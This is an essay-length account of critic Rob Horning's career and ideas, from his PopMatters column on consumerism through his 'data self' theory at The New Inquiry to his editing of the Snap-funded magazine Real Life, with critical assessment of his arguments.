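# Rob Horning: His Career and Ideas, from Marginal Utility to Internal exile

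## Consumerism and identity: the Marginal Utility column at PopMatters

Rob Horning is an American critic of consumer culture and technology. From at least 2004 until February 2012, he wrote Marginal Utility, a column and later also a blog, for PopMatters, an online magazine of popular culture. In the 2010s he was executive editor of The New Inquiry, an online magazine of essays and criticism, where he kept posting under the Marginal Utility title until December 2017, according to the magazine's *Rob Horning* page. From 2016 to 2022 he edited Real Life, a magazine about living with technology funded by Snap, the company behind Snapchat. He now writes the newsletter Internal exile, much of it about generative AI.

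According to PopMatters' *Rob Horning* page, he earned a BA and an MA in English literature and began a doctoral dissertation on eighteenth-century commercial fiction and book reviews. He never finished it because he was more interested in the social theory, economics and sociology he was reading on the side. The dissertation was already related to his later writing on consumer culture, since novels written to sell, and reviews recommending which ones to buy, are an early part of that culture.

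PopMatters' index of the column shows monthly instalments from October 2004 to September 2006, but it also has older pages, so the column may have started earlier. By July 2006 Horning was directing readers to a Marginal Utility blog, where he posted more often. PopMatters lists ten posts in the two weeks from 20 May 2010, and the last one listed is from 3 February 2012. It credits him with 1,566 posts in total, which presumably includes his music, film and television reviews. He also kept a Blogspot site of the same name, running by January 2005, where he tried out arguments in rougher form.

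### What the title refers to

Marginal utility is the economists' term for the extra satisfaction a person gets from one more unit of something. Suppose a listener would pay $20 for a first album this month, $12 for a second, $6 for a third and $2 for a fourth. At $10 each, she buys two, getting $32 worth of music for $20, a gain of $12. She doesn't buy the third because it is worth only $6 to her. If the price drops to zero, she takes all four and gains $40, so by this reckoning free music can only make her better off.

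This calculation assumes that the listener's wants are fixed, and Horning objects to that assumption. In *The demonstration effect* (2005), an early Blogspot post, he discussed the ideas of James Duesenberry, an economist who criticized the view that people are always calculating and that theorists can take their wants as given. Duesenberry's "demonstration effect" is the tendency to want more after seeing what other people have. If he is right, the $20 and the $12 depend on what the listener's friends own, and there is no reason to expect them to stay the same when the price changes.

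Consumerism, as Horning uses the word, is a way of life in which people seek identity and satisfaction mainly through what they buy. In *The New Frontier* (2005), he based his account of it on the work of two sociologists. Colin Campbell argues that goods appeal to people through daydreams. A branded product lets the buyer imagine another life, and when the daydream wears off, the next product starts a new one. Arlie Hochschild compares shopping to the American West, where people once went to start over. Horning himself worries about authenticity, or being true to oneself. Advertisers present daily reinvention as a way of "finding yourself", but he argues that as the market spreads into family life, people run out of feelings that nobody has tried to manipulate. They then have nothing to compare against to tell a true self from a bought one.

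### The columns of 2004 to 2006

In his October 2004 column, *Convenience and the Cost of Free Music*, Horning calls convenience "a reduction" because people let go of the needs that take effort, such as having friends, and keep the ones they can satisfy quickly. Most people think of convenience as added power, since it lets them satisfy more needs in a day. He also calls it parasitic because some of the pleasure moves from the thing to its delivery, until the iPod matters more than whatever is on it.

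Horning's main example is *Forever Changes*, an album by the 1960s band Love. In high school he knew one person who owned it and had to pester him for a tape. By 2004 he could hear it with a few clicks, and he thought it had lost some of its meaning now that he didn't have to search for it. The critic Walter Benjamin had used the word "aura" for the authority that a unique object has and its copies lack, and had expected copying to destroy it. Horning thinks copying instead strengthened the aura of rare objects, which people now prize for their rarity alone, while everything easy to copy became too easy to get to carry a shared meaning.

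Horning's argument depends on how far the value of the four albums to the listener falls once music is free. Suppose she then plays nothing twice, and the albums are worth only $5, $3, $2 and $1 to her. Her gain is $11, a dollar less than when she was paying. The argument is therefore coherent, and free music could leave her worse off, but Horning's only evidence about how far the values fall is his own memories and a general impression of other people. He is also ambivalent about free music. In the same column he cheers on piracy as the record industry's deserved punishment for selling people CDs of albums they already owned, and he wonders whether to despise the scrupulous few who won't join in.

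Horning himself gave the best reply seven years later, in *Convenience of Streaming Services* (2011). Sam Adams had worried at the AV Club that Netflix and Spotify would teach people to neglect any art that took effort to find. Horning answered that the effort of getting hold of something is not necessarily connected to the ability to understand it. Living next door to the Prado does not make Goya as easy to understand as a newspaper comic. He added that people who prescribe difficulty to others are imposing "a status hierarchy that favors them". That description fits the teenager with the tape, who valued the record partly because hardly anyone else had heard it.

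He distrusted efficiency even more at home. In *Efficient families* (2005), posted two months before a column titled "Inefficient Intimacy", he argued that closeness takes open-ended time, and that people can recognise it by their own sudden willingness to be inefficient. Following Hochschild, he then described a loop in which advertisers persuade workers that they need more things, and workers put in longer hours to pay for them, then make up for their absence with presents that take still more hours to pay for. Meanwhile the office, where colleagues joke and hand out praise, begins to feel more restful than home. Some of the details are implausible, such as the observation he credits to Hochschild that many people have more spouses than jobs over their lives. But the loop is specific enough for a sociologist to check against working hours and spending.

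The history behind this argument is shakier, because Horning writes as if the family had once been a refuge that the market later entered. Viviana Zelizer, a Princeton sociologist whose book is the subject of Times Higher Education's *Cupid is no stranger to Mammon*, uses American marriage-law cases to argue that money and intimacy mix all the time. If they always have, the family was never a refuge from money. Horning partly recognized the problem. He ended *The New Frontier* by asking whether capitalism made intimacy inefficient or whether intimacy had always been inefficient, but he didn't answer the question.

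Katja Grace takes the opposite side from Horning. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes with some distaste, she defines a romantically efficient person as one who gets more affection for the same amount of searching and pining. Her view conflicts with Horning's less than it sounds, because she wants to save time on the search, and a couple who found each other quickly can still spend as much unproductive time together as they like.

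*Thrift Store Gentry*, from November 2004, is about shoppers who believe they have opted out of competing for status. Horning and his friends in Arizona bought heaps of second-hand clothes and golf clubs at a dollar apiece, and awarded themselves "scoreboard", a sports radio term for the respect that comes from simply winning. They meant the word as a joke about American competitiveness, but Horning says that having a word for it made them keep score in earnest, and they bought things they had no use for because the win was too good to pass up. In his view, they were playing a purer version of the status game, since the usefulness of the goods hardly mattered. They were still looking for an object that would show people who they were and save them the trouble of getting to know strangers.

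The column's sharpest passage is about newly made copies of old Mötley Crüe tour shirts. Horning first sees the buyers as phonies who never went to the concert or even hunted through a thrift store for the original. Then he admits he was no better, because a shirt from the Salvation Army is just as far from its first owner's life, and the copy imitates the fun of finding one there.

Arc Digital's *The Thrift Stores Are Alright*, written in response to a later wave of complaints about middle-class thrifting, accuses the complainers of idealising ordinary shops. That criticism mostly doesn't apply to Horning, since he finds the same contest in retail, where latecomers to a trend look like conformists. It is harder for him to explain what made the original tour shirt authentic, since the band sold it at a merchandise stand. If a shirt bought there can express a real attachment to the music,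 then a purchase can be sincere, and he needs some way to tell sincere purchases from insincere ones. He only hints at one at the end, where he hopes to stake his identity on "what I can accomplish rather than what I can amass".

By July 2006 he had a similar complaint about creativity. Richard Florida, in *The Rise of the Creative Class* (2002), had told cities to attract creative workers by being tolerant and bohemian. Horning (2006), in *Freak-flag Creativity*, replied that creativity of this sort is a wardrobe and a zip code. He compared hipsters to Calvinists. A Calvinist cannot know whether God has chosen him, so he piles up fine possessions as a sign of it; a hipster cannot measure whether he is creative, so he piles up the right films, bands and T-shirts. For a better account Horning went to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued in BusinessWeek that the innovations that matter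 most are millions of small changes to daily procedures, and that these need no free-spirited self-expression. (Hanson kept a copy of the column on his university web space.)

The comparison with Calvinists is good, and it explains why people never stop buying, because no purchase settles the doubt. But Horning also says that creativity thrives where people can inspire each other with ideas, which comes close to conceding Florida's case. Someone who believes this has a sound reason to move to Austin or New York.

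### From shopping to Facebook and Google

Horning's turn toward online services begins in the column, again with music. In *Information Whirlwind* (PopMatters, January 2006), he describes friends who spent the late 1990s downloading everything they could find, then burned it to disc and indexed it instead of listening. Later, bloggers began giving away whole albums. He suggests that they wanted prestige, like the gift-givers in the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's studies of archaic societies, but that they undercut themselves, because once anyone could hear a rare record, having heard it impressed nobody and only the physical LP still did.

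Then he tried Pandora, a service that builds a personal radio station from the musical traits of songs the user likes. Such a service, he wrote, will "flesh out your musical identity for you". Pandora listeners don't need other people to learn from and show off to, as collectors had, and Horning expected them to become only more of what they already were. He may still be right about the isolation, but Pandora's choices in his own test were not narrow. When he told it that he liked the West Coast Pop Art Experimental Band, a psychedelic group of the 1960s, it played him Haircut 100, a British pop group of the 1980s.

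Over the next five years, Horning's writing shifted from consumer goods to platforms, online services such as Facebook that host what users post and profit from their activity and data. In *You Are What You Post*, published on Andrew Sullivan's widely read blog in December 2010, Pollock (2010) relayed Horning's argument that sharing things online is a form of work. Horning thought people would find this work meaningful because it feels so much like leisure or self-expression. He allowed that, combined with welfare payments, it might support a less exploitative society, though he did not expect that under present conditions.

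In *Facebook and credit worthiness; What is post-Fordism* (2011), Horning discussed Adam Arvidsson and Elanor Colleoni's calculation of what users' work was worth to Facebook. The company's reported profit for 2010 was $355 million, or about 70 cents per user, which makes it hard to say that it was robbing anyone of much. Horning accepted this but argued that users put in a great deal of time for very little economic value, and don't mind because to them it is social life. Facebook can waste their effort because it pays nothing for it. On this account, the company gains control over the connections between people, which investors then turn into a share price.

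His larger argument that month draws on Marx, who held that employers could exploit workers only after workers had won the freedom to sell their labour. Horning thinks Facebook repeats this with the self. Users gain new control over how they present themselves, and in using it they put their friendships and tastes into a form that companies can measure and sell. In his words, "identity-making power is being liberated to be exploited". A post on fashion from the same weeks shows how directly this argument grew out of the shopping columns. Roland Barthes had argued that fashion magazines exist to stop buyers from calculating. Horning countered that buyers still calculate, but now about the value of their personal brand.

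Horning had a Facebook page himself and did not claim that the site made people miserable. He thought it harmed how people read each other, because once everyone assumes that everyone else is managing an image, sincere people seem to be doing it too. This describes some users perceptively, probably those with a blog to promote. It is also very hard to refute, because even a person who shares baby photos with her aunts and never thinks about her brand counts as caught in the system.

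Horning could be just as quick to dismiss awkward evidence about paid work. In August 2011 he wrote about the sandwich chain Pret a Manger, which sent mystery shoppers to check that staff were cheerful and told new employees not to "hide your true character" from customers. He thought it close to insane to make authenticity a job requirement and enforce it with bonuses. According to the newspaper report he quoted, Pret's yearly staff turnover was about 60 percent, compared with 300 to 400 percent for fast food generally. This is some evidence that the workers disliked Pret less than he did, but Horning attributed the low turnover to Stockholm syndrome.

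The column's titles show its subject shifting toward social media. None of the 24 monthly columns from October 2004 to September 2006 has an internet company in its title. In July 2011 Horning titled a post "The End of the Consumer Society", and PopMatters also has an undated one called "Twitter As Scoreboard, As Anomie", which applies "anomie", a word used earlier in connection with thrift stores, to a social network. Of the last twelve posts listed, from 11 January to 3 February 2012, four have Facebook or Google in the title. Two more are about the "data self", his name for the identity that emerges when social media collect and process a person's data and show them the result.

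## The data self: Horning at The New Inquiry

Horning moved to The New Inquiry at the start of February 2012. *The Algorithmic Self*, by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2015), cites a post there, "Notes on the 'Data Self'", and dates it to 2 February, a day before the last post that PopMatters lists. A post titled *The New Inquiry* on the historians' blog S-USIH reported that the magazine had taken over two blogs, Marginal Utility and Aaron Bady's Zunguzungu, around the time it began selling a monthly issue.

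### The magazine and its editors

According to Nieman Lab's *The New Inquiry* (2014), Rachel Rosenfelt and friends started the magazine in 2009 as a Tumblr account, publishing long essays on a site that most people used for pictures. The magazine ran no ads and kept its essays and blogs free, but subscribers who paid $2 a month also got a PDF issue. When it reached a thousand subscribers, Rosenfelt quit her day job and began paying contributors $50 each, spending about $1,000 an issue on writers.

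Horning was executive editor of The New Inquiry by April 2013, when Benjamin Wachs (2013) called him that in *The "Social Media Self" now has a manifesto*, which attacked one of his papers. That year, Rosenfelt was editor-in-chief, Malcolm Harris was a senior editor, and Sarah Leonard was an editor. The contributing editors included Nathan Jurgenson, a social media theorist who later became editor-in-chief of Real Life. The New Inquiry still lists Horning as a contributing editor.

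Horning told Full Stop, a literary website, in a questionnaire that he had become incapable of doing the research first and the writing afterwards. Instead he posted everything, wrote at once to digest what he was reading, and went back to combine the fragments only if he felt encouraged. Asked how writing online becomes significant, he answered that thinking about it made him want to quit writing. He thought that limited space and rigid deadlines push print editors toward reliable writers and friends, while an online editor can look for people who don't see themselves as professional writers. But he also thought that online statistics tempt people to write for the numbers. The New Inquiry had less reason than most magazines to try to increase its traffic, since it sold no ads, and Rosenfelt told Nieman Lab that she rarely checked it.

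### How the idea took shape

The data self began as one of these fragments, a few days before the move. In *The new strategies of desire* (2012), posted on 23 January, Horning discussed Ernest Dichter, a market researcher of the 1950s who used Freud's ideas to explain why people buy things. Dichter advised typewriter makers, for example, to model their machines on the female body. Retailers now learn more by recording what thousands of shoppers do, and Horning thought people had begun to see themselves in the same way. Freud held that people cannot see the truth about themselves because they repress it, whereas on the newer view they lack the computing power, since each person remembers only one life and a company can compare millions.

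Two days later, in *The Rise of the Data Self*, he named the idea and described how people try out something that feels self-expressive in a medium that gives them numbers back, then wait for the numbers before deciding whether what they expressed was true. His examples included Amazon's recommendations, people who track their own sleep and calories, and Facebook's Timeline, which arranged a user's posts as a life story.

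Suppose a woman posts two photographs one Saturday, one of a loaf she has baked and one of the novel she is reading. The site's software shows the loaf to 200 of her friends and the novel to only 30. One in five of the people who see each picture likes it, so by evening the loaf has 40 likes and the novel has 6. She used to think of herself as a reader who sometimes bakes, but now she decides that baking is who she really is. She posts more loaves, the site suggests baking groups, and within a few months her page shows a baker, and the like counts seem to confirm it. Her friends had no preference between the two pictures, but she took a difference in how many people saw them as evidence of who she is.

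People worried about how others saw them long before Facebook. Horning adds that a company now decides who gets to react and hides that decision from the person who relies on the result.

Jurgenson replied on 30 January in *The Data Self (A Dialectic)*, on a blog hosted by The Society Pages. He thought Horning had described how people produce data but neglected how the data produce people, a mistake he called "agentic bias". If Spotify publishes a listener's songs on Facebook, she may pick slightly different songs, and even if she doesn't, she hears them differently because she knows others can see her choices. Jurgenson compared this to travelling with a camera in hand, and argued that everyone now always has the camera in hand. In the baking example, the woman would see each loaf as a possible photograph before she cut it, including the loaves she never posted.

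The criticism was partly unfair. One line Jurgenson quoted against Horning was Facebook's description of Timeline, and another was Horning's summary of an assumption he was attacking. Horning had also written that companies show people what others with similar data are doing, "and hence what we ourselves should be doing", which describes data shaping a person. Horning replied in the comments the same day. He agreed that his dialectics needed sharpening, but the charge surprised him because he thought of himself as having "an almost cartoonish structuralist bias". He added that companies build the data self partly from information about other, statistically similar people.

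On 31 January he set out the argument in four steps on his own blog. By then he was using Jurgenson's capitalised "Profile" for everything a person has online. He now stated outright that the real self emerges from the processing and does not exist before it, and he reused that sentence almost unchanged in his 2013 paper. He made less use of Jurgenson's subtler point about experience. In the paper he wrote mostly about how people judge and present themselves, and hardly at all about what listening to a song is like for someone who knows her friends can see what she plays.

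Horning had argued that social media force all of a person's selves into one profile. A reader commenting on his outline pointed out that people keep different selves on different sites, chatty on Facebook and political on Twitter. Horning granted this but thought the companies wanted to merge them. Another reader, who signed herself Sally under Jurgenson's post, imagined a man called Fred who buys adult diapers for a housebound relative and then gets advertisements for retirement condos. Fred knows who the diapers are for, so he has no reason to accept the identity the company gave him. Horning didn't reply to her, but his theory needs an answer, because it doesn't explain why people would believe some of these identities, as with the loaf, and laugh at others, as with the diapers.

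### "Google Alert for the Soul"

Horning gave the fullest version of his argument on 2 March 2013 at Theorizing the Web, a conference Jurgenson had founded with PJ Rey. In *Google Alert for the Soul* (2013), he suggested that people now wait for news of themselves much as they would wait for a Google alert, an email sent when a new page mentions a chosen name. His argument has six steps.

1. Consumerism taught people that each of them is born with a unique inner self, which they can display by buying things. Authenticity in this sense was always a fiction, but goods that looked authentic made it easy to believe.
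2. Social media make the fiction hard to keep up. They confront people with a record of their own inconsistencies, and the constant checking for likes leaves people feeling like self-promoting phonies.
3. Anyone who wanted to keep the old ideal would almost have to leave social media, and people cannot afford to, because a profile is becoming a condition of taking part in economic life.
4. So people change the ideal. They become faithful to the self that platforms put together from their data, and whatever they don't share stops counting.
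5. This has real comforts. Nobody can fail to express her true self if a platform tells her what it is, and a self made of numbers can always grow.
6. But the data self cannot exist apart from the platforms. People who live this way fear disconnection more than phoniness, and underneath that they fear that something important in their lives cannot be turned into data at all.

In Horning's view, someone who lets platforms define her has already given up the claim to be original. He ended by hoping that she might also stop thinking of identity as "personal property" and enjoy life online without a reputation to manage.

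The third step is weaker than Horning made it sound. He had stopped using Facebook by January 2012, as he mentioned in *Facebook's False Frame of Reference*, and he kept working as a writer and editor. He still used Twitter and Tumblr, though, so he is only a partial counterexample. The fourth step is a factual claim about what people believe, but he supported it with theory, drawing on at least six theorists in a short talk and citing no survey or interviews with users. In *The Bohemian Horizon*, a dissertation on New York's new little magazines, Mushett (2016) calls The New Inquiry's writers "high theory anarchists" and warns that such magazines can become esoteric to anyone outside their own subculture, which is a fair description of Horning's paper.

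The hope does not follow from the rest of the argument. Horning conceded that the data self still has to create value by managing its reputation, and nothing in the six steps would make anyone stop. If people did give up owning their identities, the new owner would most likely be the company that stores the data.

### Objections and borrowings

Wachs read the paper as a recommendation. He accused Horning of wanting to hand our existential freedom to an algorithm and return to the Middle Ages, when people were whatever their community told them they were. He added that medieval people at least had standards to live up to, whereas the words "character" and "virtue" never appear in the paper. Wachs mostly misread Horning, who was describing something he disliked and near the start called becoming oneself "a crappy job". But a reader who reached the hopeful ending could understandably take the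 comforts in step five as a recommendation.

Wachs ended with a better objection. Horning had assumed that modern authenticity grew out of shopping, but Aristotle and Montaigne did not think about the self that way, and people who follow them lose nothing when consumer authenticity collapses. Horning came closer to answering this in a 2016 talk, *Mass Authentic*. He acknowledged that the philosopher Charles Taylor uses "authenticity" differently, to mean the effort to build a society in which individuals can emerge, and argued that marketers had kept the idea of the individual but dropped the effort to build that society.

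He also had more of a standard than Wachs credited him with. In *Me Meme* (2014), his paper for the next year's conference, he argued that social media offer people more chances for self-expression than they have things to say, so people borrow a self from the network. That November, in *Social Media Is Not Self-Expression*, he asked whether PJ Harvey would have finished her album *Rid of Me* if she had posted each demo on Myspace as she made it. He thought validation was nice but a limited goal for creative work. This resembles the hope he expressed in his thrift-store column ten years earlier, that he might base his identity on what he accomplished.

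The web developer Tantek Çelik objected to the name. In a 2013 note on his website, he called "data" reductive, because data have no meaning and Horning's subject does. He proposed "cyber self", partly for the echo of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. That fits the loop between the likes and the next loaf well. But "cyber" also suggests a separate online world, an idea Jurgenson had spent years arguing against, and the meaninglessness of data suits Horning's purpose, because in his account people supply the raw material and wait for a platform to process it into a meaning.

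Pasquale took up the idea for a political argument. He added the philosopher Ian Hacking's observation that classifying people changes them, since they learn the category and adjust to it. Pasquale pointed out that internet companies keep their categories secret. Facebook might one day label a user slightly depressed and show her happier posts, and she would have no way to find out about the label or dispute it. His remedy is for people to hold commitments that don't come from the platforms, such as those of a religious tradition, and he worries that platforms keep users from realising "their own authentic ends". Horning had hoped to get rid of that notion, so Pasquale agrees with him about the problem but wants nearly the opposite solution. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf (2022), in *Picturing the Self in the Age of Data*, also borrowed the term. He uses it more broadly than Horning first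 did, for the selfhood that comes from constantly dealing with networked systems, including cash machines and shop tills.

### Control without belief

In *No Life Stories*, a 2014 essay on the media scholar Mark Andrejevic's book *Infoglut*, Horning wrote about measurements that people never see. Andrejevic argues that the companies and agencies behind mass surveillance want a statistical model of the population and have little interest in anyone's secrets. They need data on ordinary people most of all, because they cannot spot the unusual until they know what is normal. They then sort people. Horning used himself as the example. A company includes him in various data sets and uses them to decide which prices, jobs, insurance policies and status updates to offer him, without needing to persuade him of anything or forbid him anything. He wrote that this kind of control is "indifferent to whether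 or not I 'believe' in it", and that if he gave up his phone and social media he would merely register as an eccentric.

Andrejevic imagines that people who buy a particular car in a particular place and a certain brand of toothpaste turn out to be more likely to pay their credit card debt late. If a lender finds this pattern and raises such customers' interest rate from 15 to 25 percent, a woman who owes $5,000 pays $1,250 a year in interest instead of $750. That makes her more likely to pay late, and her late payments then confirm the pattern. She cannot dispute a rule she has never heard of, or organise with the other customers it affects, because she doesn't know that anyone has grouped them together. Anonymous records would not protect her either, because the lender can find the pattern in other people's anonymous data and apply it to her later.

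Horning is right that her beliefs make no difference here. But later in the same essay he argued that people hand over more data the less they trust their own life stories, and there belief matters a great deal. He also discussed a study that found a correlation between intelligence and curly fries, and imagined people eating the fries and feeling clever. The fries would only have that effect on someone who believed the study. So sorting people doesn't depend on what they believe. Collecting their data sometimes does, though a shopper who pays by card produces data whatever she thinks of herself. Horning didn't distinguish the two cases, so he seems to have claimed more than he showed.

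Belief became more important again in Horning's later posts. In the 2013 paper he had expected the data self to push authenticity aside, but this had not happened, and he opened the 2016 talk by asking why we can't get rid of the idea. He answered, there and in a shorter post, *Mass authentic* (2016), that consumer culture itself produces authenticity. Advertisers encourage people to long for a life outside commerce, then sell them things that seem to come from it. This works only on people who want to believe, and Horning called the result "a self-imposed gullibility". He also thought many people feel more real when they get more likes, which made metrics another way to feel authentic.

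In *Social media as masochism* (May 2016), he suggested a motive for sharing that requires no belief in the numbers. He began with Natasha Dow Schüll's research on machine gamblers, who play to lose themselves in the routine, and with a 1988 paper by the psychologist Roy Baumeister. Baumeister argued that masochism offers relief from the burden of being a self, and that the burden grows with the esteem a person has to keep up. Horning thought a risky or embarrassing post could bring the same relief. While the person who shares it waits, her pulse races and she can think of nothing else. Meanwhile the archive maintains her identity for her. He admitted that parts of this were less plausible, in particular the idea that people escape the self-consciousness of social media by using it more.

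If he was right, the woman might post a picture of a burnt loaf because she wanted the anxious half hour afterwards, and forget the count by morning. The site would still have her data and could sort her by it just as well as if she had believed every number.

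## Technology as lived experience: editing Real Life, 2016 to 2022

A month after his post on masochism, Horning joined Real Life, a new web magazine run by Nathan Jurgenson, who had argued with him about the data self in 2012. Jurgenson recalled in his launch statement that he knew Horning from Twitter before meeting him at Zuccotti Park during the Occupy Wall Street protests. The three senior editors were Horning, Alexandra Molotkow, a founding editor of the online magazine Hazlitt, and Sarah Nicole Prickett, who had founded the magazine Adult. Soraya King was managing editor. Prickett had left the masthead by January 2017, and the other four stayed to the end.

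Jurgenson began his statement with *Videodrome*, David Cronenberg's 1983 horror film in which people feed videotapes into their bodies. He called it the best film about the internet because it has no separate digital world. He had long attacked what he called "digital dualism", the habit of treating online and offline as two places. In his view, a woman who reads a text from her sister at dinner is still at the dinner, and the text is part of it.

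Real Life was not meant to cover technology as an industry. Jurgenson ruled out gadget reviews and gossip, promised one piece every weekday, and wanted contributors who did not think of themselves as tech writers. The first essays appeared on 27 June 2016. The editors did not keep up the daily pace, and by March 2020 they had run nearly 500 essays, or about one every two weekdays. They did find the kind of contributors Jurgenson wanted, and the magazine's list includes a physician, a librarian and an architectural designer. The editors invited pitches for cultural histories of household objects and for essays on feelings that digital media had made common.

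In 2012 Jurgenson complained that Horning neglected the experience of living with one's own data. Real Life's entire purpose was to cover that experience.

### Snap's money

Snap, then called Snapchat, paid for the magazine. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that it was "fully funded" and would say no more, according to a comment on Product Hunt's *Real Life* page. The Next Web's *Snapchat’s launching a digital magazine focused on the intersection of life* (2016) described Snapchat as the owner, whereas Jurgenson mentioned only funding. The marketing writer Ann Handley found it "a little baffling" that an app known for impermanent selfies would invest in long essays.

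Jurgenson had worked for Snapchat as a sociologist since 2013, and the company had paid for the venue of his conference, Theorizing the Web. He wrote that Snapchat had never asked for control over the conference and that Real Life would have editorial independence too. He also admitted that the arrangement was "not without conflict".

Snap's money let Real Life run without ads, so its editors had no financial reason to care how many people clicked. It also paid much better than The New Inquiry, which had started its writers at $50 each. Real Life's *Contributors* page offers $800 for longer features and $500 for shorter ones. If those rates held throughout, the first 500 essays cost between $250,000 and $400,000, or very roughly $70,000 to $110,000 a year, not counting editors' pay. Covering that yearly cost would take some 3,000 to 4,500 subscribers at The New Inquiry's price of $2 a month.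 Without Snap, many of these essays would probably not have been written, or would have earned their writers almost nothing.

Snap's money could have influenced Real Life even if no executive ever intervened to kill an essay, because editors and writers know who pays them and can avoid the subject of Snap without being told. The published work gives this suspicion some support, but not much. Several essays attack Snap's kind of product. Chris Gilliard, in an October 2018 essay that Real Life reprinted in its anthology for the year, argued that personalised surveillance technology will make racists "more comfortable and protected in their racism". In the same anthology, Ana Cecilia Alvarez explained why she gave up her iPhone for a flip phone, which amounts to rejecting Snapchat too. In 2019 Sara Reinis criticised automatic "Memories" features for pushing people to shape their life stories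 as influencers do, and Snapchat has a feature called Memories.

The editors' headlines named companies other than Snap, however. The anthology's subtitles mention YouTube and Amazon. Four of Horning's weekly columns between February and April 2019 were about YouTube. Others that year discussed Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but none of the opening passages collected on Real Life's *Weekly Newsletter* page mentions Snapchat. YouTube was bigger and more often in the news, which may explain the difference.

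The magazine's criticism also suited its funder, Snap. Horning's account of the data self depends on permanent archives and public like counts, which Facebook had and Snapchat mostly lacked. Snap could therefore pay for sincere attacks on its rivals' designs and seldom feel the need to interfere. His later argument about companies sorting people by their data does apply to Snap, which sells targeted advertising, but it covers so many companies that none has much reason to object.

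### Virtual reality and the weeping reader

In *Apathy Machines*, published in Real Life on 2 July 2018, Horning returned to the eighteenth-century commercial fiction of his unfinished dissertation. He disputed the claim that virtual reality is an "empathy machine" because a headset puts the wearer in someone else's place. Jeremy Bailenson, a Stanford researcher, also promotes it as "experience on demand", and Horning argues that the two descriptions conflict. A homeless person cannot end the experience after seven minutes by taking off a headset. An experience that the wearer chooses and ends at will is a commodity, something made to be sold, whose price hides the relations between the people who made it. He thinks it mainly teaches the wearer that feeling ethical is enjoyable.

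Horning traces the confusion to Adam Smith, who held that a bystander shares a sufferer's feelings by imagining himself in the same position. Horning focuses on the role of imagination, because the bystander feels what he supposes the sufferer feels and need never find out whether he is right. In late eighteenth-century England, this idea fed the "cult of sensibility", in which strong emotion at pitiable scenes counted as proof of virtue. Novelists wrote such scenes, and readers who did not cry had reason to worry about their character.

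The novels also showed her how to respond. In Samuel Richardson's *Pamela*, other characters read the heroine's letters after the reader has seen them, so the reader can compare her reaction with theirs. Horning concludes that such a book teaches people to consume books in solitude and to mistake this for morality. He sees the same pattern in what the sociologist Eva Illouz calls "emotional competence", the middle-class skill of analysing and reporting feelings, which helps people get good jobs. He says it "reifies" emotion. Reification is Georg Lukács's term for when relations between people come to look like fixed things with a life of their own. On this account, sympathy becomes a qualification that one person holds rather than something between two people.

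The history is the best part of the essay, but Horning's own example weakens his argument. He accuses virtual reality's promoters of wanting to make politics superfluous, yet after seven minutes of simulated homelessness, Bailenson's viewers were more likely to sign a petition for higher taxes to help the poor, which is a political act. Admittedly, signing a petition straight after taking off the headset takes little effort. But Horning's argument depends on vicarious feeling replacing help, so that people who have wept over a novel do less than they otherwise would, and he offers no evidence for this. Smith's theory, as he summarises it, suggests the opposite, because an onlooker who is hurt by the sight of misery has a selfish reason to relieve it, and her help would be just as useful to the homeless man.

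Olivia Rosane's companion essay makes a more modest claim. According to the introduction to Real Life's *Empathic Consumption* issue, it argues that empathy may help people build alliances but is not enough for understanding power. The introduction adds the psychologist Paul Bloom's point that people empathise more readily with those they already identify with. If he is right, empathy felt through a headset would be a poor guide to who needs help, even if Horning is wrong that all our emotions are self-interested.

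### Thinking like a bot

Eight weeks earlier, Horning had been more hopeful about imagining other minds, at least those of machines. *Bot Feelings*, his introduction to an issue of 7 May 2018, describes a Twitter account called the Rob Horning Bot. Someone had given it his picture and a program that rearranged the words of his thousands of tweets. Much of the result was nonsense, but he wished he had written some of it. He was flattered, but wondered whether the joke was that a few lines of code could replace him. Recommendation systems gave him a similar feeling. This tidier double is a version of the data self, and he was less afraid of being replaced by it than of coming to prefer and imitate it.

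Sherry Turkle described the computer in 1984 as a companion that makes no emotional demands. She and Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, thought people debased themselves by growing attached to such a program. Horning replies that they overrate human conversation, much of which is small talk recited to get through a purchase. He also points out that people have often denied others personhood in order to exploit or kill them. He sees the same exclusion in assuming that whatever doesn't think as we do cannot really think, so trying to understand a bot on its own terms could be good training against it.

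He also suggests that networked computers give people a sense of thinking as part of a group, and that losing control can be a sign of belonging to it. Imagining life as a machine, a small program running inside something larger, might weaken individualism and would mean "thinking unselfishly rather than thinking without feeling".

The ethical argument is stronger than this last step. The bot consisted of Horning's tweets, and the recommendations came largely from his history. He described them as offering him a more predictable version of himself, and it is hard to see how imitating that would make anyone less selfish. The network's owners also decide what the group sees. Horning had already failed to address this problem in 2013, when he hoped that people would stop treating identity as property.

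The introduction is also hard to reconcile with *Apathy Machines*. If imagining a homeless man's feelings is projection, imagining a bot's should be worse. Horning could answer that he wants people to notice how a bot differs from them, not feel what it feels. The distinction is real, but it applies at least as well to the homeless man, whom anyone can ask about his experience. Once companies were selling chatbots to the public, Horning wrote about them mainly as commodities.

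He had been choosing essays on the subject since the magazine's first year. One editor selected each themed package in Real Life's *Special Issues 2016* (2017), and the contributors' page lists "Bots" under Horning's name. That package includes "Verbal Tics" by Jacqueline Feldman, a writer who had worked in artificial intelligence. Horning returned to her essay in 2018 when he made his point about control and belonging.

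### The weekly column and the end of the magazine

In January 2019 Horning started a weekly column for Real Life. In the first instalment, *Take This Stranger from My Boat*, he warned that it might resemble his old New Inquiry blog, and listed his usual interests as consumerism, the construction of identity, and how companies use the word "authenticity". But he now often began with something that had happened to him. He described queuing for a human cashier instead of using the self-checkout, and admitted that a "serene feeling of self-righteousness" kept him in line. That June he began deleting his old tweets, the same sort of material that had fed the Rob Horning Bot, partly because machine learning algorithms could scrutinise them.

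In "Let Me Have This Dust" (22 February 2019), Horning wrote about GPT-2, an early large language model, a type of generative AI trained on large collections of text to produce new text on request. OpenAI had declined to release the latest version, saying it was too good at writing readable text. Horning observed that calling research "dangerous" apparently helps to get it noticed.

By September Horning was discouraged. He kept seeing Amazon's Echo, a speaker that listens for commands, in other people's homes, and it made him think that "tech criticism has basically failed". It had failed if judged by sales of the Echo, but Jurgenson, the editor-in-chief, had set the magazine a different aim, a wider understanding of the web as "neither good nor bad". A reader could get that from Real Life and still buy the speaker. Horning seems to have wanted more from criticism than Jurgenson had promised.

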